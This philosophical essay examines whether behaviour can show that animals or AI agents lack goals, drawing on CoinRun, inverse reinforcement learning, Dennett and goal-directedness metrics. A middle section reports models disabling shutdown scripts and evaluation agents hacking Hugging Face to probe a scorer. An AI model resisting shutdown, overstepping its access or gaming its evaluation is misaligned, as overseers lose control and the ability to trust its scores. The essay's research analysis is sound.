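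Heyes and Dickinson also argue that testing animals in natural conditions can't show whether they have beliefs about their behaviour. Evolution has fitted the behaviour to those conditions, so it will look sensible there either way. Only an unusual setting, where the normal behaviour stops working, can reveal the difference. They are right, so an experimenter can't avoid odd settings altogether, but she can check whether the oddness itself caused the failure. Hershberger's second group provides such a check, since those chicks also faced food that moved when they moved, and they did well.

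An animal that badly wanted the food and knew where it was could still fail because of the reversal. Someone trimming her own hair in a mirror often moves the scissors the wrong way because the mirror reverses the usual link between eye and hand, not because she doesn't want a haircut. The chicks' failure is evidence that they lacked the belief Heyes and Dickinson were testing for, but hardly any evidence that they lacked a desire for food. Nor does it show that they lacked intentionality in the broad sense, because they ran after one particular cup wherever it went.

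Another reason Heyes and Dickinson want tests that an animal can fail is that people readily see intentions in a sunflower that turns towards the sun or a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched. Heyes and Dickinson argue that realism about intentionality won't be credible until someone can say when an intentional explanation is unacceptable. An attribution of belief that no behaviour could count against has the same fault as the definition of pain Spaemann objected to, which no patient's complaint could count against.

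### The wasp at her burrow

The best-known story of an animal failing such a test is about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, she repeats this however many times the experimenter moves the cricket, which seems to show that she does not understand what she is doing.

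In 2013, Fred Keijzer traced the story back to its origins and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the behaviour in 1879, saw one wasp repeat her inspection about forty times. But when he tested another colony, the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Later researchers also found that wasps did not usually repeat the inspection endlessly. People who retold the story usually left out the wasps that changed their behaviour.

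Even a wasp that never changed her routine would have failed only a fairly narrow test. Her persistence would suggest that she does not take into account that she has just inspected the burrow. But she also retrieves the cricket every time, as we would expect if her goal were to get it into the burrow.

### Running past the coin

Experiments on trained agents can separate possible goals more cleanly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels where reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the end of the level, then tested it with the coin moved elsewhere. The agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, which is strong evidence that the coin was not its goal. It reached the end skilfully, so general incompetence can't explain why it missed the coin.

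It's unclear whether the original agent could recognise a coin away from its usual place. Agents trained with a few randomly placed coins were much better at finding them, which shows that an agent with this design can learn to do so, but not that the original agent noticed the coins it passed. An agent that can't recognise coins in new places can't be steering by them there, so this question matters less than whether Adams's rats had learned that the pellets were bad. If they hadn't, he could have concluded nothing about their goal from the experiment.

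The researchers used the same method in other games. In one, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents tended to collect more of them than they could use. In another, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they generally went for the gem, so what they had learned to pursue depended more on colour than on shape.

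An observer of the coin agent can be more confident about which goal it lacked than about which goal it had. Spaemann made the opposite comparison for intentional acts, thinking that people could be surer of their presence than of their absence. One well-designed change, moving the coin, can rule out the coin as the goal. It doesn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the end of the level or to move right, because reaching the end normally involves moving right. Separating those goals would take another test, such as a level whose end was on the left. Any claim about what the agent wanted instead of the coin has to hold up against every rival that anyone thinks of.

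### What language-model agents were after

Language-model agents are harder to test because experimenters usually change an agent's situation by changing the text it reads, and any change of wording may have several effects at once. A 2025 dispute about whether models try to keep themselves running shows both this difficulty and the value of the method.

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In some runs, models including OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script and carried on. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or only to finish the problems, which they could not do if the computer shut down.

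Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind separated these explanations by telling the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. This instruction removed much of the reason to finish, but a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have had reason to resist. The resistance disappeared, even in o3. This is good evidence that self-preservation did not drive the resistance in their version of the experiment, though a model might have a weak goal of self-preservation that it gives up when an instruction is clear enough.

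Palisade then tested many more prompts and models. Some models still interfered with the shutdown when the prompt explicitly told them not to, and the rate depended on how clear the instruction was, where in the prompt it appeared, and how strongly the wording suggested self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result therefore can't show that language models in general have no wish to survive. Confusion about priorities can't fully explain the later cases either, although a model's obedience to an instruction may depend on details unrelated to a wish to survive.

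Investigators sometimes have to judge an agent's goal after the event, when they can't choose the conditions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that they were less likely to have been trying to get the answer keys.

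The record was unusually full, because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Messages between cooperating agents can be better evidence of what they are pursuing than a chatbot's answer to a question about its wishes, since the agents may act on the messages. But the record comes from a single set of events, and the two motives are closely related, because learning how a scorer works could, like stealing the answers, be a way to get a better score. METR's judgement is about what the agents were mainly trying to find out, so it doesn't show that they would have ignored the answers if they had found them.

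A researcher could test this further by giving similar agents a complete description of the scorer, in a sealed copy of the evaluation, and seeing whether they still tried to break in. If they stopped, that would support METR's reading. If they carried on, she could make the answer keys worthless, for example by telling the agents that the questions had changed, and see whether that stopped them. With each change, she would also have to check that the agents had read and believed what she told them, for the same reason that Adams checked whether his rats would work for the pellets.

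### From one setting to others

A successful test of this kind supports the claim that the system lacks one particular goal in the conditions tested. To extend that claim, an observer needs a reason to think that other conditions would make no difference. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, for example, went to the cheese in some mazes but not in others.

We can sometimes deny much more if we know what a system can detect and what it has experienced. Colin Allen's *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* argues that only a creature with certain abilities, and usually certain experiences, could hold a given belief, so evidence that it lacks them is a good reason not to attribute the belief. Allen discusses the suggestion that someone might light a cigarette because he believes the theory of relativity is false and thinks that lighting up is how to say so in his questioner's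 language. We can normally dismiss this without an experiment, because hardly anyone has had experiences that would lead to such a belief.

The same reasoning applies to goals. If the grid agent receives only its own position as input, and the food appears in a new random place each time, the agent can't detect where the food is until it reaches it. It might still search for food, but it can't be heading for the food's location. The observer can rule out that goal in every grid of this kind, including those she has never watched, because she is relying on how the agent works as well as on what it did.

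## Why any behaviour fits some goal and also fits none

Moving the coin ruled out one goal. An observer could go on to test the agent for an interest in food, light, walls and corners. Even if it showed no interest in any of them, she couldn't conclude that it has no goals, because anyone can write down a goal that fits whatever the agent does. Its behaviour also always fits the claim that it wants nothing. Both results have short mathematical proofs, and they hold however long she watches.

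### A reward for every policy

A policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions, is optimal for a reward function if no other policy would collect more total reward. Suppose the grid has 100 squares, with four possible moves from each, and someone rolls a die to decide which way the agent will always move from each square. This gives one of about 10⁶⁰ possible policies, and nobody chose it for a purpose. But it is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for the move the die selected and 0 for any other, because the agent then collects the highest possible reward at every step. A reward function can be constructed in the same way for any other policy, so every policy is optimal for some reward function.

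Researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out what an agent wants from what it does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero reward for everything, because every policy does equally well under it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this silly, and they are no use to someone who wants a robot to learn a task from an expert. But no behaviour rules out the zero function, which is the closest this mathematics comes to describing an agent that wants nothing.

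To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. This is a sensible way to identify an agent's goal if it has one, but it can't show that it has one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) offers a solution for agents that also receive a bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent takes better actions more often without settling on one, so how often it takes each action indicates how much it values that action. The observer has to know beforehand that the agent works this way.

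The same point matters in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will have goals. According to coherence arguments, an agent will lose out by its own standards unless its choices maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea ends up with her original tea and three pence less. Some people have concluded from these arguments that any sufficiently capable system will pursue goals.

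Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, objected to this in 2018. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that values exactly those twitches highly. Even the woman with the tea may be maximising utility, if she enjoys swapping drinks. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. She may be right about how systems will develop, but an observer still can't tell from this whether a particular twitching robot has a goal.

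### Deciding what counts as a goal

Every behaviour fits some reward function, so anyone who says that a system has no goals must mean something narrower by "goal" than a reward function that fits what the system does. If the definition is narrow enough, behaviour can count as evidence against the system having goals.

Suppose an agent keeps pacing between two squares, A and B, although it could stay on either. If goals can only concern where an agent is, it has a reason to leave A only if B is more rewarding, and a reason to leave B only if A is more rewarding. Both can't be true, so no goal of this kind favours pacing over standing still. But a night watchman paces between two doors because he wants to have checked each of them recently. If goals can also concern what an agent has done, pacing can fit a goal. The observer can't learn from the pacing which of these definitions of a goal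 to use.

### Three ways to turn left

People often fail to do what would serve their goals. Someone who loses at chess usually didn't want to lose, so to infer what a player wants from the result, an observer has to know how good the player is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

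An agent that turns left at every junction may like turning left and choose well, or dislike turning left and choose badly. It may also want nothing and turn left only because its wiring makes it.

| Reading | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses well, likes left | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Chooses badly, dislikes left | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
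| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards |

All three readings predict a left turn every time, so a thousand left turns leave the odds between them unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy has three such readings. They also prove that every reward function fits every policy given a suitable planner, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever its reward function. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so running more experiments wouldn't solve the problem.

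Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiments revealed what rats were working for, but only on the assumption that a rat that wants something tends to work for it. A perverse rat that always does what it likes least would behave in exactly the same way. It would press the lever because it disliked the food, then press less once falling ill made it like the food. Adams and Dickinson were right to ignore this possibility. The conclusion that Langosco and colleagues' agent was not after the coin depends on a similar assumption.

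### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Preferring the simplest reading does little to help an observer choose among the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A program can compute the agent's policy from any reading that fits by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no such reading can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that has the policy also needs only a few more lines to construct each of the three readings. All three are therefore about as simple as any reading that fits.

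Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code. So if a woman looks after herself, the explanation that she wants to live is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to die and is very bad at achieving it.

These results assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly. Someone could invent a language that expresses her preferred reading in one character and makes every other reading very long, but she would need a reason to use it.

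Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the three simple readings. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the false claim that she wants nothing over the true account of what she wants.

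The "wants nothing" reading is a weaker alternative when behaviour is complicated. A strong chess program can respond to more positions than anyone could list, so the shortest description of its policy is probably something like "search for moves that lead to checkmate". Saying that the program wants nothing means putting this whole policy into its planner, which moves the goal to another part of the description without removing it. The left-turning agent's planner contains no such goal. Even so, the chess moves alone don't require anyone to attribute a goal, because an unimaginably large table of positions and replies, like the one in Block's conversation machine, could produce the same moves without any search.

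### Spaemann's comparison again

Spaemann thinks that people can be more certain of intentional acts than of their absence. From behaviour alone, they could be certain of neither. They could not rule out every goal, because some goal always fits the behaviour. They could not establish that there is a goal either, because a planner that ignores its reward function always fits too. The man waving at Mars may want to move the planet and have a very poor idea of how. He may just enjoy waving, or he may have a disorder that makes his arms move. Asking him would not settle the matter from behaviour alone, because his answer is more behaviour and helps only if he means what he says.

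Spaemann can reply that his interpreter assumes some rationality and a largely shared view of the world, so he never claimed to find intentions in bare movements. With these assumptions, the interpreter can rule out the perverse planner and treat speech as more than noises that a planner happens to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions. They also think people must share them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

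But the same assumptions can also support denying that an agent has a goal. If agents are usually competent at getting what they want, a hungry agent that keeps walking past food it has noticed probably doesn't want it. Behaviour alone can't establish either that an intention is present or that it is absent, so if people can be more certain of intentions than of their absence, that must be because of what they assume about one another.

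### The lectern that wants to stay put

Interpretivists have a way to reduce the number of readings. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways people predict what a thing will do. They can apply the laws of physics. They can rely on the thing's design, as someone does who expects an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or they can adopt what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great variety really has beliefs and desires.

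He starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and relaxes this assumption only when circumstances require it. He therefore rules out the possibility that an agent that always turns left hates turning left, unless there is some special reason to believe it. This still leaves open whether the agent likes turning left or wants nothing.

Dennett notes that one could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, as such an agent would. But the description doesn't help anyone predict this, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. In chess, by contrast, a player often has dozens of legal moves but only about half a dozen reasonable ones. Someone who assumes that the player wants to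 win can rule out most of the moves in advance, even in an unfamiliar position.

The left-turning agent is like the lectern, because "it wants to turn left" predicts nothing that "it turns left" does not. The goal constructed for the agent with the die adds no predictions either, since nobody could write it down without first listing the move from every square. On Dennett's view, we can deny such goals on the basis of behaviour, because there is nothing more to wanting something than the pattern that makes the want useful for prediction, and so the agent cannot secretly want to turn left.

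Dennett draws no sharp line between things with beliefs and things without them. A simple thermostat might have half a dozen states that resemble beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and enough other additions like these, it could no longer do any other job. Dennett would then say that it has beliefs about heat. This makes intentionality a matter of degree, so flatly denying that a system has it would often be too simple.

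### Useful to whom?

A realist may object that usefulness depends on the observer and so can't make it true that a system has a goal. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat can predict it without saying that it wants anything. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a version of this objection in which Martians can predict every human movement by tracking particles. If having beliefs depended on whether someone found it useful to attribute them, we would have beliefs from our point of view but not from the Martians'.

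Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable. He replies that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagines a human and a Martian listening to Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and Mrs Gardner asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by calculating an extraordinary number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The Martian has missed a real pattern, because many different sequences of movements would have brought the two people and the wine to the house.

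*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes a pattern real. Dennett prints frames of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with different amounts of random error. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the errors takes far fewer bits, since ten bits are enough to locate each error and all nine take 90. With enough errors, this method saves nothing. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern in behaviour could therefore be real even if the Martians never noticed it.

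This answers the worry about observers, but it doesn't distinguish goals from other patterns. "It wants to turn left and does what it wants" is much shorter than a list of a thousand left turns, so by this test alone the left-turning agent would have a goal. Dennett's comparison for the lectern is stricter, because the goal had to improve on what people could already predict. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly proposes that behaviour is goal-directed if a program that predicts it from a goal is shorter than one that predicts it mechanically. The twitching robot fails this test. But the test needs a rule for which programs count as mechanical. Without one, anyone can copy the calculation that uses the goal and call it mechanical, which makes the two programs about equally long.

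A realist can also accept that the pattern is objective but deny that it is a goal. The motions of the planets have a compact description, but hardly anyone thinks that planets want to go round the sun. Dennett contrasts his "mild realism" with the view of Jerry Fodor, who thought that the pattern of belief must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which capture something real about the forces on objects but are not separate parts of them.

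When two interpretations predict a system's behaviour equally well, Dennett allows that there may be no fact about which is correct. A strong realist says that one may be correct even though behaviour can't show which.

Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, challenges realists with the example of Cog, a humanoid robot then under development at MIT. He thinks that if Cog could recognise a thorn as harmful and quickly remove it, its engineers would not care about the complaint that it still lacked something essential to our own acts of removing thorns. They would want to know what the robot would fail to do without the missing ingredient. That is a fair question for engineers, who need a robot that works, but a realist wants to know what makes it work, and two robots could remove thorns equally well for different reasons.

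### What each side has to assume

An interpretivist has to decide which goals to consider, how much rationality to assume, and which rival description a goal must improve on. For people, Dennett starts with a list of basic desires that includes survival, food and comfort. We have no such list for a language model, and the coin experiments suggest that the reward used in training is an unreliable substitute. The interpretivist also has to assume that the behaviour she has seen is a good guide to what the system would do in other situations. Given these assumptions, she can deny that the system has a particular goal if attributing it doesn't improve her predictions, and she can deny that it has any goals if none of the ones she considers improves them.

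A realist needs a view of which internal processes a goal requires and how they would affect behaviour. Suppose she thinks that wanting food requires an internal state that represents food and guides action. If she also has reason to think that such a state would usually send a hungry agent towards food it can detect, then a hungry agent that ignores food it can detect probably doesn't want it. Without some such link between internal states and behaviour, she can't infer from the agent's behaviour whether it wants the food. She can look for the link inside similar systems, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze-solver.

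The left-turning agent shows how much these assumptions matter. If all the walls of its maze connect to the outer wall, turning left at every junction and turning round at dead ends will eventually bring it to the exit. An observer who considered only whether it wants to turn left would miss the possibility that it wants to get out. To test that possibility, she could open a door in plain view on its right. If the agent leaves through the door, an interpretivist has a reason to attribute the goal of getting out, because that goal predicts the move and "it turns left" does not. If the agent turns left again, the interpretivist has a reason to deny that it has the goal. A realist would agree with the denial only if she thought an agent trying to get out would have noticed the door and recognised it as an exit.

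## What a score of zero goal-directedness means

To decide whether the goal of getting out of the maze improves her predictions, the observer needs to know how well she could predict the agent without it. Several groups of researchers have proposed formulas that make this kind of comparison and give a number for how goal-directed a system is. The formulas compare the system's behaviour with different things, so a low score doesn't mean the same in all of them. This matters even for a score of zero, which looks like proof that a system has no goals, something Spaemann thought nobody could provide.

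### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between physical and intentional explanations into a calculation. A "device" explanation gives a rule for what the system does in response to each input, while an "agent" explanation describes what the system is trying to achieve and how often it makes mistakes. They start by giving each kind of explanation a probability of one half, then observe the system and update with Bayes' theorem.

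A falling stone should be classified as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that merely responds to the current position. Yet a mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

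The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. If the triangle is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. That restriction still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, including one for following walls.

Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps along an empty row towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it in the same row. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, this path has a probability of about 1 in 44 if the triangle is an agent and 1 in 286 if it is a device. The path is less probable for a device because the observer has to learn from the path itself which of the four moves the triangle makes, whereas for an agent she can predict the moves from the balloon's position. Her probability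 that the triangle is an agent therefore rises from 50 to 87 per cent.

Now suppose the red balloon is also behind the triangle, and the triangle takes the same ten steps because it wants to reach an empty corner. The corner is not on the list of goals, so each step looks like a mistake by an agent that wants a balloon. The probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 0.04 per cent. An observer who didn't know how short the list was would take this as overwhelming evidence that the triangle has no goal.

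The list of devices can also be too long. If it included every rule a computer can follow, some rules would copy an agent's calculations, so the device explanation would never do much worse than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising rules that take a long time to compute. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar comparison but uses randomly drawn policies in place of devices.

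### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a method that considers only what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent. If the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, the method could conclude that it wants to stop the water. The paper also points out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to it could not shorten it.

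They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse slips and goes the opposite way a quarter of the time, so it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time by heading right and 30 per cent by heading left. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it will head left when it knows the cheese is usually there instead. If it knows the ice has become so slippery that it usually slides backwards, it should head away from the cheese's likely position. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it does not meet this definition of an agent.

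Failing this test doesn't show that a system lacks a goal. Most of Hershberger's chicks failed a similar test, although they wanted the food.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If an engineer replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat most trained game-playing systems the same way. The policy no longer changes after training, so in general only the policy and its training together make up an agent.

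This verdict is less clear for language models. A model told in its prompt that "left" and "right" have swapped meanings may adjust its moves without further training. Whether it adapts depends on how the researcher tells it about the change, and if it fails to adapt, it may not have understood the instruction.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test in *Discovering Agents* can give two answers about the same mouse. The test separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanisms", such as the rule it uses to decide. A researcher can describe the same situation with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only if she includes them. The test also gives only a yes or a no, although goal-directedness seems to be a matter of degree.

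### How much a goal improves predictions

MacDermott and colleagues therefore define a score that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better someone can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

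- U is a utility function, which states the supposed goal by giving each outcome a value.
- π is the policy of the system under study.
- D is one of the system's decisions, and Σ_D adds up the results for all of them.
- Pa_D is the information that the system has when it makes decision D.
- dom(D) is the set of options for that decision and |dom(D)| is how many there are, so 1/|dom(D)| is the probability of each option under random choice.
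- m is a model policy, which predicts what a system pursuing U would do. For every level of success at U that is possible, there is one model policy or more, and each is as random as it can be while achieving that level.
- m(D | Pa_D) is the probability that the model policy gives to the option the system chose.
- E_π is the average over what the system really does.
- max means that the score comes from whichever model policy predicts best.
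- log is the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat.

Including every level of success lets a clumsy system count as pursuing a goal. Giving each model policy as much entropy, or randomness, as possible avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and smells which side the cheese is on. It goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best model policy also goes to the cheese with probability 0.9. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.33. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.37 nats.

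A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese half the time, the best model policy is a coin toss, which predicts no better than random guessing, so the score is zero.

The score also measures evidence. At 0.37 nats a choice, the mouse's behaviour is on average about 1.4 times as probable under the best model policy as under random choice. After ten such choices the total is 3.7 nats, or a factor of about 40.

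A mouse that goes to the cheese only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because some of the model policies do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Under the current formula, a zero means the mouse's choices are unrelated to the cheese, not that it avoids the cheese.

A system also provably scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese, every policy is equally successful. The only model policy is then the most random one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than random guessing. A prisoner could long for rain and still score zero for rain, whatever he did in his cell.

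### A light that nobody recorded

An agent might turn right whenever a light is on and left whenever it is off, with the light on half the time. A researcher who doesn't know about the light would see the agent turn each way half the time. If she tested for the goal of being on the right and the goal of being on the left, the agent would score zero for both, even though anyone who could see the light could predict every turn.

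The researcher has to include the light both in the information the agent has and in the outcomes that the goal is about. If the supposed goal still concerns only which side the agent ends up on, nothing in it makes the model policies respond differently to the two states of the light, and the score stays at zero. Once the outcomes include the light, she can consider the goal of being on the right when the light is on and on the left when it is off, for which the agent scores 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness shows fully only if the description of the outcome includes the instruction.

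Leaving out the light can also make the agent seem to have a goal it lacks. If the light is on 90 per cent of the time, the agent turns right 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.37 for the goal of being on the right.

When nobody knows what a system's goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in some set and take the highest. If the only outcomes are getting and not getting the cheese, there are effectively three functions to consider: one that assigns more utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns more to not getting it, and one that assigns the same to both. With more complex outcomes, an algorithm has to search for the function with the highest score.

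The score depends heavily on the set of goals considered. If goals can concern the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model for a goal about the text it writes. But if the set leaves out the system's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

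The same behaviour can get two very different scores. Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. An agent that pursued the official reward but moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 nats for that reward. The same agent scored 26.1 nats when the algorithm searched for a goal that fitted its behaviour better.

In another experiment, the agent always behaved optimally. Its score for the official reward was 37.8 when the goal region was a single square and 16.8 when the region was three squares long. A larger target is easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. With the larger target, the search for a better-fitting goal still gave a score of about 34. The agent was heading for the nearest squares in the region, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted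 its moves better than the official one.

With the single square, the search found a goal that scored 34.3 on average, slightly less than the 37.8 for the official reward. The algorithm can stop at a goal that is good but not the best, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score in the set. A search like this that returns a score near zero may have missed a goal in the set.

### Is it able to do better?

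None of these scores separates an agent that doesn't want the cheese from one that wants it but has lost its sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved. Their score is:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result the model's abilities allow. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly.

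In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each one any number of times, but the readings are noisy. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's abilities should let it average 17 centimetres but its towers average 16, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

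To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues had each model measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it also had to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

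They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have made full use of theirs on every task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

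Models often did badly at a task without getting a low score for goal-directedness. None of them was perfect at planning two towers and then building them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still got very high scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers that someone else had specified, but it did no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower.

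Long conversations can make language models less accurate, but they don't seem to explain the poor results. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they did the whole task by themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they still fell far short of what it could build, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, not just an accident of one task.

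The score here measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score still doesn't show that the model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops after one reading may be pursuing that other goal very effectively.

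The score also depends on whether the model tries hard when the researchers measure its abilities. If it is as careless with a single block as with a whole tower, the researchers will underestimate what it can do, and it will score 1. If a model is so bad at measuring that its best effort would be no better than chance, R_c equals R₀ and the formula divides by zero. Such a model has no score, so nobody can tell from its towers whether it was trying.

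The experiments did not include models that reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The results apply to models from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Wrong moves on the right map

Someone walking to the station may take a wrong turn because their map is wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for errors of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose internal workings anyone can study. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from completely open to maze-like, and the model tried each one ten times.

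The model did worse on harder grids. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 67 per cent in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a grid's particular layout.

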